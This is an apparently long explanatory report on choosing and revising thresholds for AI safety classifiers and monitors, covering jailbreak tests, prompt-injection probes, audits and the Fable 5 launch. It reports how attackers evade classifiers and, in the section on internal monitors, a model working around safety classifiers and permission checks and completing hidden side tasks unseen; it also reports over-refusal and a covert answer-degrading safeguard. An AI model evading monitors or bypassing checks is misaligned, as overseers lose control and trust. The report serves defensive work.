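With one threshold, a person who believes the cost ratio is 1,000 would allow every request that scores between 0.73 and 3.04, and a person who believes it is 1,000,000 would refuse all of them. That range covers about 23% of harmless traffic. If a second check is available, neither person would refuse without a check any request that the other would allow. They still disagree about how many requests to check, but sending a harmless request for a check is only a fiftieth as bad as refusing it.

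With checks available, the minimax regret rule allows requests that score below about −0.1, refuses those above about 2.7, and checks those in between. It refuses 0.9% of harmless requests instead of 12%, and its largest regret falls from the equivalent of 1.1 million false alarms a day to about 120,000. But it checks more than half of all traffic, which is reasonable only if a check really is as small a burden as assumed.

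The quality of the check matters too. If it caught 90% of attacks instead of 99%, the complete disagreement would return for scores between 1.49 and 1.77, a range that contains about 3% of harmless traffic. If the same wording fooled both classifiers, the check would help even less.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's guardrails against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse show what a second check can do in practice. Anthropic trained the first version on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. A prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by paid participants but refused too many harmless questions.

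The revised version, announced in February 2025, cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, wasn't statistically significant, so the true figure could be quite different. In a public demonstration, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on attacks. Four got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, and one of them used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many questions.

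The January 2026 version uses two stages. Cunningham and colleagues first tried a small language model that screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. They then replaced the small model with a probe, which adds almost no computation because it uses activations the main model already produces. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system based its final decision on a weighted average of their scores.

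Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a second check, not a refusal. Refusing 5.5% of requests would be unacceptable on most services, but the second stage cleared all but about one in 110 of the exchanges it received. The first stage also has to flag generously because the second stage checks only what the first one flags. In the numerical example, the classifier catches 92 of 100 attacks at a threshold that flags 5.5% of harmless requests, but only 39 at one that flags 0.05%.

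Cunningham and colleagues ran the complete system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where its decisions didn't affect users. It would have refused 0.05% of requests. Attackers spent over 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system needs about 1% extra computing.

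These results are impressive on cost but weaker on refusals and robustness. The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% compares figures from different traffic and different methods. When the team measured several systems on production traffic, its reconstruction of the older design refused 0.073%, and the earlier two-stage version without a probe refused 0.036%, which is less than the final system. The evidence of greater robustness is also thin. The earlier two-stage version had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. If the final system were no better, there would still be nearly a 50% chance of finding no more than one in 198,000 attempts. Experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for the earlier version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

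The probe seems to be useful alongside the stronger classifier. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a language-model classifier's scores than the scores of two language-model classifiers did with each other. Pairing the probe with a language-model classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two language-model classifiers. This suggests that a second check should, if possible, work differently from the first.

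### Gemini's two-stage classifier

Google DeepMind's cyberattack classifier for Gemini is closer to the two-threshold rule than Anthropic's system, which never refuses a request on the probe's score alone. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the probe flags high-scoring prompts by itself, and a language model checks only those in the middle band.

The team considered two ways to set the band. One puts both thresholds the same distance from the probe's ordinary threshold. The other searches all pairs of thresholds for the best tradeoffs between cost and error, which makes sense because mistakes at the two ends of the band have different consequences.

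When the probe passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. Passing on more cases increased the error. This can happen even when the language model is generally the better classifier, because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong, particularly at extreme scores.

The error bars are wide and most of them overlap, so the ranking could change with more data. The saving in compute is much clearer. One combination of the probe and Flash had a lower measured error than Flash alone and used about a fiftieth of the compute.

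### When a monitor flags an agent

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, so even a low false-alarm rate can interrupt it often. In Anthropic's Claude Code auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to one retry. The program calls in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and stops if no one is available. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and independent errors, a harmless session would take about 5,000 actions on average to reach twenty blocks. An agent that keeps attempting something dangerous would reach the limit much sooner.

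Auto mode's second stage can only overturn flags from the first stage, a fast filter, so the full system misses more dangerous actions than the filter does alone.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that can stop an agent's conversation, and developers have no general way to resume it. The user may therefore lose the whole conversation to a false alarm. This is more disruptive than auto mode's response, so it justifies a higher threshold if everything else is equal. The monitor also reviews actions asynchronously, while the agent keeps working. Stopping the conversation doesn't undo anything the agent did before the flag, such as deleting a file or sending confidential data.

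OpenAI advises developers of agents that do cybersecurity work to check proposed actions before they run. It recommends denying unauthorised actions, pausing ambiguous or high-risk ones for human approval, and blocking actions when no review is available.

OpenAI uses a different arrangement for its own research. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anomalies to automated investigators. High-priority alerts page security and research staff, who must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% of the computing power of the work it covers.

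If work continues after a flag until someone confirms a problem, a slow reviewer makes each real problem worse. OpenAI's rule limits this delay to about 30 minutes, but a model can do a lot of damage in that time. If work instead pauses until someone clears the alert, each false alarm holds it up for longer when the reviewer is slow.

### The limits of human review

Human review is often the response people trust most, but it is slow and has limited capacity. Suppose reviewers can read 10,000 flags a day and 11,000 arrive. After 30 days, the backlog is 30,000 flags and a new one waits three days. A false-alarm budget that matches reviewers' capacity prevents this on average, but a busy week can still create a queue. Reviewers can read the most serious flags first, but the others then wait longer.

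Reviewers also tire. Turan's simulation assumed this, and Anthropic has measured something similar. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and approve or deny an agent's commands. During each session, the agent's approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers denied it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

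The testers stopped only six dangerous commands that auto mode let through, so adding human review would have raised the share blocked by just over half a percentage point. Giving people the final say could be much worse. If the testers had been able to overrule auto mode and had made the same decisions, only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have stayed blocked, instead of 937.

Anthropic tested its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything they owned, and they had to judge every prompt, not just suspicious ones. A trained reviewer who sees only flagged commands would probably do better. Anthropic's usage data partly support this. Users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve. People seem to pay more attention when a decision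 is unusual or clearly important, so a developer who wants careful review should ask for it rarely.

### When a milder response fails

The two thresholds have a gap between them only if:

e > h

A milder response is worth adding only if the share of harm it prevents is larger than its burden on harmless users, measured as a share of the burden of a refusal. For example, a fallback that burdens a harmless user a tenth as much as a refusal has to prevent more than a tenth of the harm. This condition doesn't depend on the cost ratio, so people who disagree about the ratio can still agree on whether the response is useful.

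The condition is easiest to meet when an attacker needs many answers over a long period. Suppose an attacker asks one question a day for ten days, and the service logs the first request and bans the account within two days. The ban prevents at least seven of the ten answers if the attacker can't easily open another account. Logging is then a reasonable response to a weak signal.

If a single response or action is enough to cause the harm, logging it for later review prevents almost none of that harm. By the time a reviewer opens the log, a fraudster who needed one convincing phishing email already has it, or an agent has already deleted a company's only backup. Banning the user may still protect later victims.

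Falling back to a weaker model fails when that model can also provide the harmful answer. A developer can test for this by sending the same harmful requests to both models and comparing how useful the answers are. The test needs repeating whenever the fallback model changes, because the new one may be more capable than the one it replaces.

For harms of this kind, the developer must respond to a flag before the model answers or acts. The options are a second check, human review before release, or a refusal. If the second check is unreliable and human review takes too long, the developer can again only allow or refuse the request, and a wrong refusal does as much harm as before.

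## Checking that the threshold holds in use

Every method for choosing a threshold relies on error rates measured before launch, and those rates can change. Suppose real users' harmless requests score 0.3 points higher on average than the test requests in the numerical example. At the threshold of 3.09, false alarms rise from 10,000 a day to about 26,000, which the developer would notice quickly. Suppose instead that attackers find wordings that lower the average score of harmful requests from 3 to 2. The classifier then catches 14 of the 100 attacks instead of 46, but the daily number of flags falls only from 10,046 to 10,014. The daily count varies by about 100 by chance, so nobody would notice the drop.

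| What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Harmless traffic differs from the test set | The flag rate misses its target soon after launch |
| A new kind of attack appears | The flag rate hardly moves, but tests with that attack show a low catch rate |
| Attackers adapt to the classifier | An account draws several flags, then sends similar requests that draw none |
| The underlying model changes | The same test prompts get different scores |
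| The labels are wrong | Test results look good until reviewers relabel a sample |

### Curated prompts and real ones

Tests often use curated prompts, which are tidier than what people type. Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much this matters for four jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful, at successive layers of the model. GradSafe uses gradients, HiddenDetect detects signs of refusal in the model's hidden states, and the fourth detector is an ordinary linear probe. The team compared these with a baseline, perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. They ran all five methods on small versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, with twelve families of attack.

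Each threshold was first set to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, the detector MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, the rate was above 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

A sample of 200 is small, but bad luck with the sample would explain a rate of only about 9%, and thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat did better. Part of MTK's problem was that its reference bank contained other Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts therefore got unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources.

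### Attacks that the new threshold misses

Resetting the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought false alarms back to roughly 5%, but detection fell. MTK's average detection rate on Llama-2 dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%, so much of its earlier success had depended on flagging nearly a quarter of harmless prompts. These are MTK's results on all four models:

| Model | False alarms, Dolly threshold | False alarms, ToxicChat threshold | Average detection, 5% budget | Worst large family, 5% budget | Average detection, 1% budget |
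|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% | 3.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% | 0.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% | 2.6% | 36.9% |

On Llama-3, MTK did worst on the SAA family of attacks, which add a specially chosen suffix to a harmful request. It caught one SAA prompt in 500, although its AUROC for the family was 0.918. These figures can both be right because the attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the top 5% of them. When the team removed the suffix from a larger set of these attacks, detection rose from 0.7% to 96.9%, so MTK could recognise the underlying requests.

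A small change in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate for a family like this. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The bell curves in the numerical example would not produce such a jump. An average over twelve families would hide it, but a developer who saw it might well accept the extra false alarms.

Changes meant to improve detection of one attack family can also reduce detection of others. The team replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts that resembled SAA attacks, and then reset the threshold. On Llama-3, SAA detection rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

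With a 1% budget, the highest average for any internal detector on any model was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3. Perplexity averaged at most 17.1%, but it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models because the suffixes look like gibberish. Combining it with an internal detector could therefore help.

The exact percentages may not carry over to current systems. The models are old and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the team had to adapt two of the detectors to some of them. One attack family had only 19 prompts. MTK's released settings ranked first or second among about 50 random configurations by average AUROC, so someone who rebuilt it should expect slightly worse results. The simulated attackers reused published prompts and did not try to evade the detectors, so detection would probably be worse against a determined attacker.

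A missed attack prompt doesn't always lead to harm. The team read 40 answers that an automated judge had labeled harmful and found that only 3 gave help that someone could act on.

### Three thresholds for a prompt-injection probe

A developer who moves a classifier to a new product has to decide whether to keep the same threshold. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested this with probes meant to detect indirect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in an email, file or web page for an AI agent to read. Each probe screens what the agent reads and sends suspicious items to a slower second check.

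They used six open models in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four applications: banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking. They trained probes on two of the applications, tested them on the other two, and compared three thresholds:

- the default, which flags anything with a stated probability above 50%
- one that flags 1% of normal items in the training applications
- one that flags 1% of normal items in the new application itself

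They also compared two kinds of training data. In the standard data, attacks tend to occur at particular points in the conversation, and a simple model that saw only positions and text lengths reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Kale and Vishwanath therefore trained a second probe with added harmless examples, including the same moments without the injection and harmless notices in the attack's format. These are the median results in new applications, assuming that 1% of items contain attacks:

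| Threshold | Second checks per million items, standard probe | Successful attacks caught | Second checks per million items, retrained probe | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 290,000 | 100% | 41,000 | 88% |
| Set on training applications | 60,000 | 80% | 37,000 | 82% |
| Set on the new application | 23,000 | 87% | 21,000 | 74% |

"Successful" attacks are those the agent obeyed. The default threshold is a poor choice for the standard probe because it sends more than a quarter of all items to the second check. The threshold from the training applications was meant to flag 1% of normal items, but in new applications the standard probe flagged 2% to 11% of them, depending on the model.

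For the standard probe, using the new application's traffic to set the threshold reduced the checks and caught more attacks. A single threshold can't do both on one body of traffic, so each application probably got its own threshold, lower where normal items score low and higher where they score high. For the retrained probe, the change reduced the checks but also caught fewer attacks, which is the usual tradeoff. A simple filter that looked only at words improved the most, from catching 38% of successful attacks to catching 87%.

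A threshold set on the application's own traffic still depends on that traffic staying the same. Kale and Vishwanath project that checks for the standard probe would rise from 23,000 to 54,000 per million if a quarter of normal items contained a harmless instruction, such as a request to bring a laptop to a meeting.

All of this comes from one synthetic benchmark, and the cost estimates assume that the second check never misses an attack. An attack rate of 1% is also high for many kinds of content.

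### Model updates

Probes read a model's internal activations, so updating the model can break them. For *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four safety-related tasks on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and tested the unchanged probes again. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning (further training on new data) did so in 43% to 54%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points after an update.

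*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that probes lost accuracy when researchers fine-tuned the underlying models. Duan recommends retesting monitors after any fine-tuning. In a follow-up test, a correction that requires no labels repaired all 111 of the damaged probes that needed repair.

Duan's figures may make quantization look safer for thresholds than it is. If an update added 0.3 to every score, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but false alarms in the numerical example would rise from 10,000 to 26,000 a day. A developer should therefore check the flag rate even after an update that doesn't change the ranking.

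Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a much larger failure in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They added artificial noise to the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) that a toxicity classifier used, and its AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a developer who monitored confidence alone could have missed the failure. But Duan's real updates did far less damage. Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as about 2% of an embedding's length, but their formula for random noise adds that much in each of roughly 900 dimensions, or about 60% of the length in total.

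A change to the monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked three reasoning models to score prompts with a limit of 16 tokens. Each model used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned no valid score in 100 attempts. Software that reads an empty answer as a default score would hide this failure.

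### Adaptive attackers and wrong labels

Running a second classifier and looking for disagreements is one defence against attackers who tune their prompts to the first. In Leong's tests, a second classifier flagged 37 of 49 attacks that had got past the first. But when the attacker had full access to both classifiers and optimised against them together, 11 of 20 prompts scored low on both. The second classifier is therefore most useful while attackers don't know about it.

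Labels can be wrong from the start, or become wrong when a developer changes the definition of harm. *Available Guardrails* (2026) distinguishes a change in definition from a change in prevalence. A developer can reweight old data if only the share of each kind of request has changed, but needs new labels if the right answers to the same requests have changed. Monitoring is also slow to detect changes in the right answers. In the paper's tests, it caught only 11.3% of small changes of this kind within 2,000 checks.

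### Why audits find so few misses

Measuring the false-alarm rate is easy when attacks are rare, because almost every flag is a false alarm. In the numerical example, the service flags 0.1005% of all requests and the true false-alarm rate is 0.1%, so the share of requests flagged is a close estimate of the false-alarm rate.

A miss is a harmful request that the classifier didn't flag. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels on flagged items alone can't put any useful limit on misses. For example, two services could have identical flags and identical labels on them, while every unflagged request is harmless in one service and harmful in the other. Reviewers who read only flagged requests would see no difference.

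So reviewers have to sample unflagged traffic. In the example, this traffic contains 54 attacks a day among almost ten million requests, or about 1 in 185,000. If reviewers read 10,000 of these requests at random, there is a 95% chance that they find no attacks. By the "rule of three", finding none in n items gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. Here the upper limit is about 3,000 misses a day, 30 times the actual number of attacks.

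The developer really wants to know the miss rate, which also requires the number of attacks caught:

share caught ≥ attacks caught / (attacks caught + upper limit on misses)

With 46 catches and up to 3,000 misses, the audit only establishes that the classifier catches at least 1.5% of attacks.

| Unflagged requests read | Attacks found, on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% |
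| 100,000 | 0.5 | 58% |
| 300,000 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 1,850,000 | 10 | almost 0% |

Even the last row gives only a rough estimate. Finding ten attacks would put the number of misses between about 26 and 99 a day, and the miss rate between 36% and 68%. Reading the requests at one minute each would take one person about 15 years. If reviewers wrongly called one harmless request in 10,000 an attack, they would report 185 false positives along with the ten real attacks.

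Better sampling can't fully solve this. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid audit needs roughly in proportion to N/m labels to show that fewer than m of N unflagged items are harmful, even if it chooses each item based on the earlier ones. But their proof assumes nothing about where the misses are, and a developer usually has some idea. In the example, 29 of the 54 misses score between 2.33 and 3.09, along with only 90,000 harmless requests. A reviewer who read 10,000 requests from that band would find about three attacks.

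The other 25 misses score below 2.33, where sampling is still unlikely to find them. If reviewers also read 10,000 of the 9.9 million requests in that range, they would have a 97% chance of finding no attacks. If they found one, it would count as 990 misses in the estimate. A new kind of attack is also likely to score this low, because the classifier has never learned to recognise it.

The catch rate on known attacks is a more practical measure. The developer sends examples from each attack family through the live system, so the number of attacks is known in advance. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) estimates that 100 confirmed cases are enough to measure a catch rate of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. This test doesn't cover attacks outside the chosen families, so small random audits are still worth doing, mainly because they might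 find attacks the developer didn't expect.

### A checking procedure

The developer can start with a silent run on live traffic, like the month-long shadow deployment that Cunningham and colleagues used. For a 0.1% budget, the threshold is the score that separates the top 0.1% of live scores from the rest, and the sample is large enough that chance has little effect on it. The run should last long enough to include weekends and other regular changes in traffic.

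A silent run can also reveal a threshold that is too high. In an earlier system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the main classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat on its own, but the full system refused only 0.036% of production traffic. In the numerical example, a false-alarm rate of 0.036% instead of 0.1% would mean catching 35 attacks a day instead of 46, only because the test data didn't match production traffic. A silent run can't show how attackers respond to being blocked.

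After launch, reviewers can read random samples of flagged and unflagged requests every week. The flagged sample shows whom the false alarms affect and whether the labels make sense. The developer should report error rates for each user group and attack family, because a low average can hide a high rate for specialists. For example, when Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two other classifiers to flag the same share of WildChat, the probe flagged a larger number of harmless scientific requests than the other two did.

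One remedy is to set several limits at once. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers chose thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while raising the false alarm rate on longer WildChat conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points. They set looser limits of 5% for single questions and for a test set of harmless requests that look harmful.

Finally, the developer should decide in advance what will trigger a change. Otherwise it is tempting to explain away each bad result as it arrives. For the service in the example, the list might look like this:

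| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The flag rate stays outside 0.08% to 0.12% for a week | Find out whether harmless traffic or attacks changed, then reset the threshold if necessary |
| The false-alarm rate for any user group exceeds 1% | Read that group's flags and retrain on similar harmless requests |
| The catch rate for a known attack family falls by 10 points | Lower the threshold for now and retrain |
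| Engineers fine-tune or replace the underlying model | Repeat every test before release |
| The definition of harm changes | Relabel the test sets |
| More than 1 in 10,000 requests get no valid score | Treat those requests as unchecked and repair the classifier |

A more capable model may need a lower threshold even if the classifier works as well as before, because each miss can do more harm. Anthropic said it set a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 has stronger cybersecurity skills.

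Software can watch for some of these triggers. Leong compared the latest 100 scores with a fixed reference sample and raised an alarm when their distributions differed too much. This caught about 87% of artificial changes in traffic, but most of those changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, which is far more obvious than a few extra attacks among millions of requests. The alarm also produced 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed traffic until Leong recalibrated it.

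Resetting the threshold automatically is risky. An attacker could send thousands of requests that the classifier is sure to flag, and a rule that held the flag rate constant would then raise the threshold. A person should look at the flags before the threshold is changed.

Any new threshold also needs new evidence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that a developer who has used audit labels to redesign a classifier can't use the same labels to certify the result. Where attacks are common enough for such audits to work, the developer can still test several thresholds on one sample if it chooses the thresholds and an acceptable level of misses beforehand. The developer starts with the lowest threshold, moves up until one fails the audit, and keeps the last one that passed.

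## How AI developers set and revise thresholds

The simplest way to set a threshold is to accept a default. Many programs flag an item when its estimated probability of harm reaches 0.5. That threshold is best only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, according to the rule for a known cost ratio.

The effect of this default depends on the classifier's training data. If the classifier in the numerical example gives probabilities calibrated to real traffic, a request needs a score of 5.34 to reach 50%, and the service catches about one of the 100 attacks a day and raises one false alarm every two days. If engineers instead trained the classifier on data that was half harmful and did not correct for this, a request needs a score of only 1.5 to reach 50%. The service then catches 93 attacks and flags 668,000 harmless requests a day. Kale and Vishwanath's standard probe also flagged far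 too much at its default threshold.

### Thresholds chosen by F-score

Another common method is to pick the threshold with the best F1 score on labelled data. F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of harmful items caught:

F1 = 2 × harmful items flagged / (all items flagged + all harmful items)

Flagging one more item adds 1 to the bottom of this fraction. If the item has a probability q of being harmful, it adds 2q to the top on average. F1 therefore rises only if q is more than half its current value. In the numerical example, the best possible F1 is about 0.10, so the service should flag requests with at least a 5% probability of harm. The corresponding threshold, 4.36, catches 9 of the 100 attacks and produces about 66 false alarms a day.

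A developer who uses this threshold acts as if one miss were as bad as 19 false alarms. F2, a version of the score that gives recall more weight, raises the ratio only to about 45. Both ratios are far below 1,000, the lowest ratio anyone in the example considers plausible.

As with a false-alarm budget, a better classifier or different test data changes the implied ratio. If engineers retrain the classifier so that harmful requests score 4 on average, the ratio implied by the best F1 threshold falls from 19 to about 4. If they instead choose the threshold on a benchmark where half the requests are harmful, F1 is highest at a threshold of 1.46, and the service flags about 730,000 harmless requests a day. F-scores are reasonable for comparing classifiers on the same dataset but a poor way to set a threshold for rare attacks.

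### Published settings

Some developers have described more deliberate choices. The figures for Fable 5 in the table below come from Anthropic's launch announcement and *System Card* (2026).

| System | How the developer set the threshold | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini cyberattack probe | Lowest weighted error rate | 0.7% of ordinary short prompts | 8.6% of short attack prompts |
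| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Most jailbreaks caught within limits on extra refusals | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 4.4% of artificial jailbreaks succeeded |
| Claude Code auto mode | Cautious filter, followed by a second check | 0.4% of harmless actions | 17% of dangerous actions |
| Fable 5, cybersecurity | Wide safety margin | Fallback in under 5% of sessions, for all topics together | 3 of 410 exploit-writing runs |
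| Fable 5, biology | Almost all biology queries flagged | No separate rate in the announcement | No rate in the announcement |

The weighted error rates and the limits on refusals correspond to methods described earlier. The safety margin is harder to classify because Anthropic describes it by the kinds of request it covers and gives no probability or cost ratio. No threshold in the table is based on a published estimate of the harm a miss would cause.

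The figure of 5% of sessions is also hard to interpret because it counts correct flags as well as false alarms, and a session can contain many requests. Up to 5% of requests could be flagged if every session had one request, but only about 0.1% if every session had 50 and flags were independent. In the numerical example, a developer who flags 5% of harmless requests treats one miss as being as bad as about 65,000 false alarms. For a developer who flags 0.1%, the number is 850. Outsiders therefore can't work out from this figure how Anthropic weighed the two errors.

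A company has some reason to keep such details private, since an attacker could use a list of the classifier's weak spots. But an overall false-alarm rate per request would reveal little about how to get past it.

### Choices left to customers

A company that sells a moderation model can give customers the scores and let them choose their own thresholds. Anthropic instead lets Fable 5's API customers choose what happens when a request is flagged. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a reason. Customers can opt in to an automatic fallback to another model, or write their own software to retry the request on one. In Anthropic's own apps, the fallback is automatic.

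So the same flag leads to a refusal for one customer and a slightly worse answer for another. In the earlier example with a cost ratio of 10,000, the best threshold was 2.27 for refusals and 1.57 for fallbacks. A single threshold for all customers can't be the best one for both responses.

Some users get different safeguards altogether. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic described classifiers that block harmful uses in real time, more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards, and exemptions that give some users unrestricted output. The company now has separate verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Vetting changes how common harm is in each group, which is a good reason to treat the groups differently.

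### Monitors for a company's own agents

Reports on internal monitors are hard to compare with reports on guardrails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases where Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks while doing internal tasks. Monitoring found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of completions, the same upper limit Anthropic had given for an earlier model, Opus 5.

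These figures include only the problems the monitors caught. If a monitor misses half of all problems, the true rate is twice the reported one. The number of flags that staff read to find these cases would also help outsiders judge the threshold.

Anthropic has some evidence about misses from LinuxArena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with its reasoning turned off and 13.9% with it on. An older model, Mythos Preview, had succeeded 15% of the time in both settings against a weaker monitor, so improving the monitor didn't fully make up for the newer model's greater skill. These success rates are only meaningful alongside the monitor's false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged everything would reduce them to zero.

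### Why Fable 5 launched with cautious classifiers

Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a company deliberately setting a threshold low and then revising it. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that defend important software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On 9 June, Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and everyone else got Fable 5.

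Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers, and work on frontier AI models. In Anthropic's apps, requests flagged in any category except the last went to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, described the settings as "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). According to the system card, the company put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and planned to improve precision later.

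Anthropic's biology classifier previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. Anthropic widened it because it was worried that well-resourced groups would use the model for dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they outperformed models built specifically for proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The same skill could help with gene therapy or with designing a dangerous virus.

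Anthropic later wrote that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The broad classifier let people use Fable 5 for everything except biology in the meantime. So the company was weighing misuse against both the frustration of biology users and a delay for all users.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should do:

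| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
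| Benign | Debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, incident response | Allow, apart from errors |

The list makes the margin easier to discuss than a threshold alone would, but it also makes "false positive" harder to define. Anthropic counts a blocked debugging request as a false positive. It would not count a blocked request from a penetration tester who has a client's permission, because the classifier is meant to block such requests even though the work is legitimate.

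### Complaints and benchmark results

Users soon found cases that were hard to defend. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, though it worked normally soon afterwards. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine work on incident response and basic forensics, although Anthropic lists incident response as benign.

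The strongest reaction was to a safeguard that made Fable 5 give less effective help, without telling users, when it detected work on frontier AI models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Researchers objected that they could no longer tell whether a poor answer was the best the model could do. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

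A low flag rate didn't prevent the backlash, because the hidden response gave people reason to doubt every answer on the subject. The cost of a false alarm in the earlier formula was therefore much higher than the loss of one good answer, and some of it fell on people whom the classifier never flagged.

The classifiers also interfered with independent tests. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, testers recorded these rates:

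| Test | Flagged or refused |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, mostly economically useful tasks | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, difficult academic questions | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These rates are higher than 5% partly because benchmarks contain more advanced science than ordinary conversations do. The rates reflect what specialists experienced better than the average over all sessions does. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the model's score on graduate-level science questions by more than 37 percentage points.

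On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% when Opus 4.8 took over. This is weak evidence of how much the fallback lowers performance, because the tasks Opus 4.8 took over may have been harder to begin with. Testers who used Claude Code also had to search separate logs to find out which model had answered.

Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to study attacks and reduce false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to test Fable 5 on those terms because it didn't want to expose its private questions. The data requirement therefore made some outside evidence about the model harder to get.

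### The return with a stricter classifier

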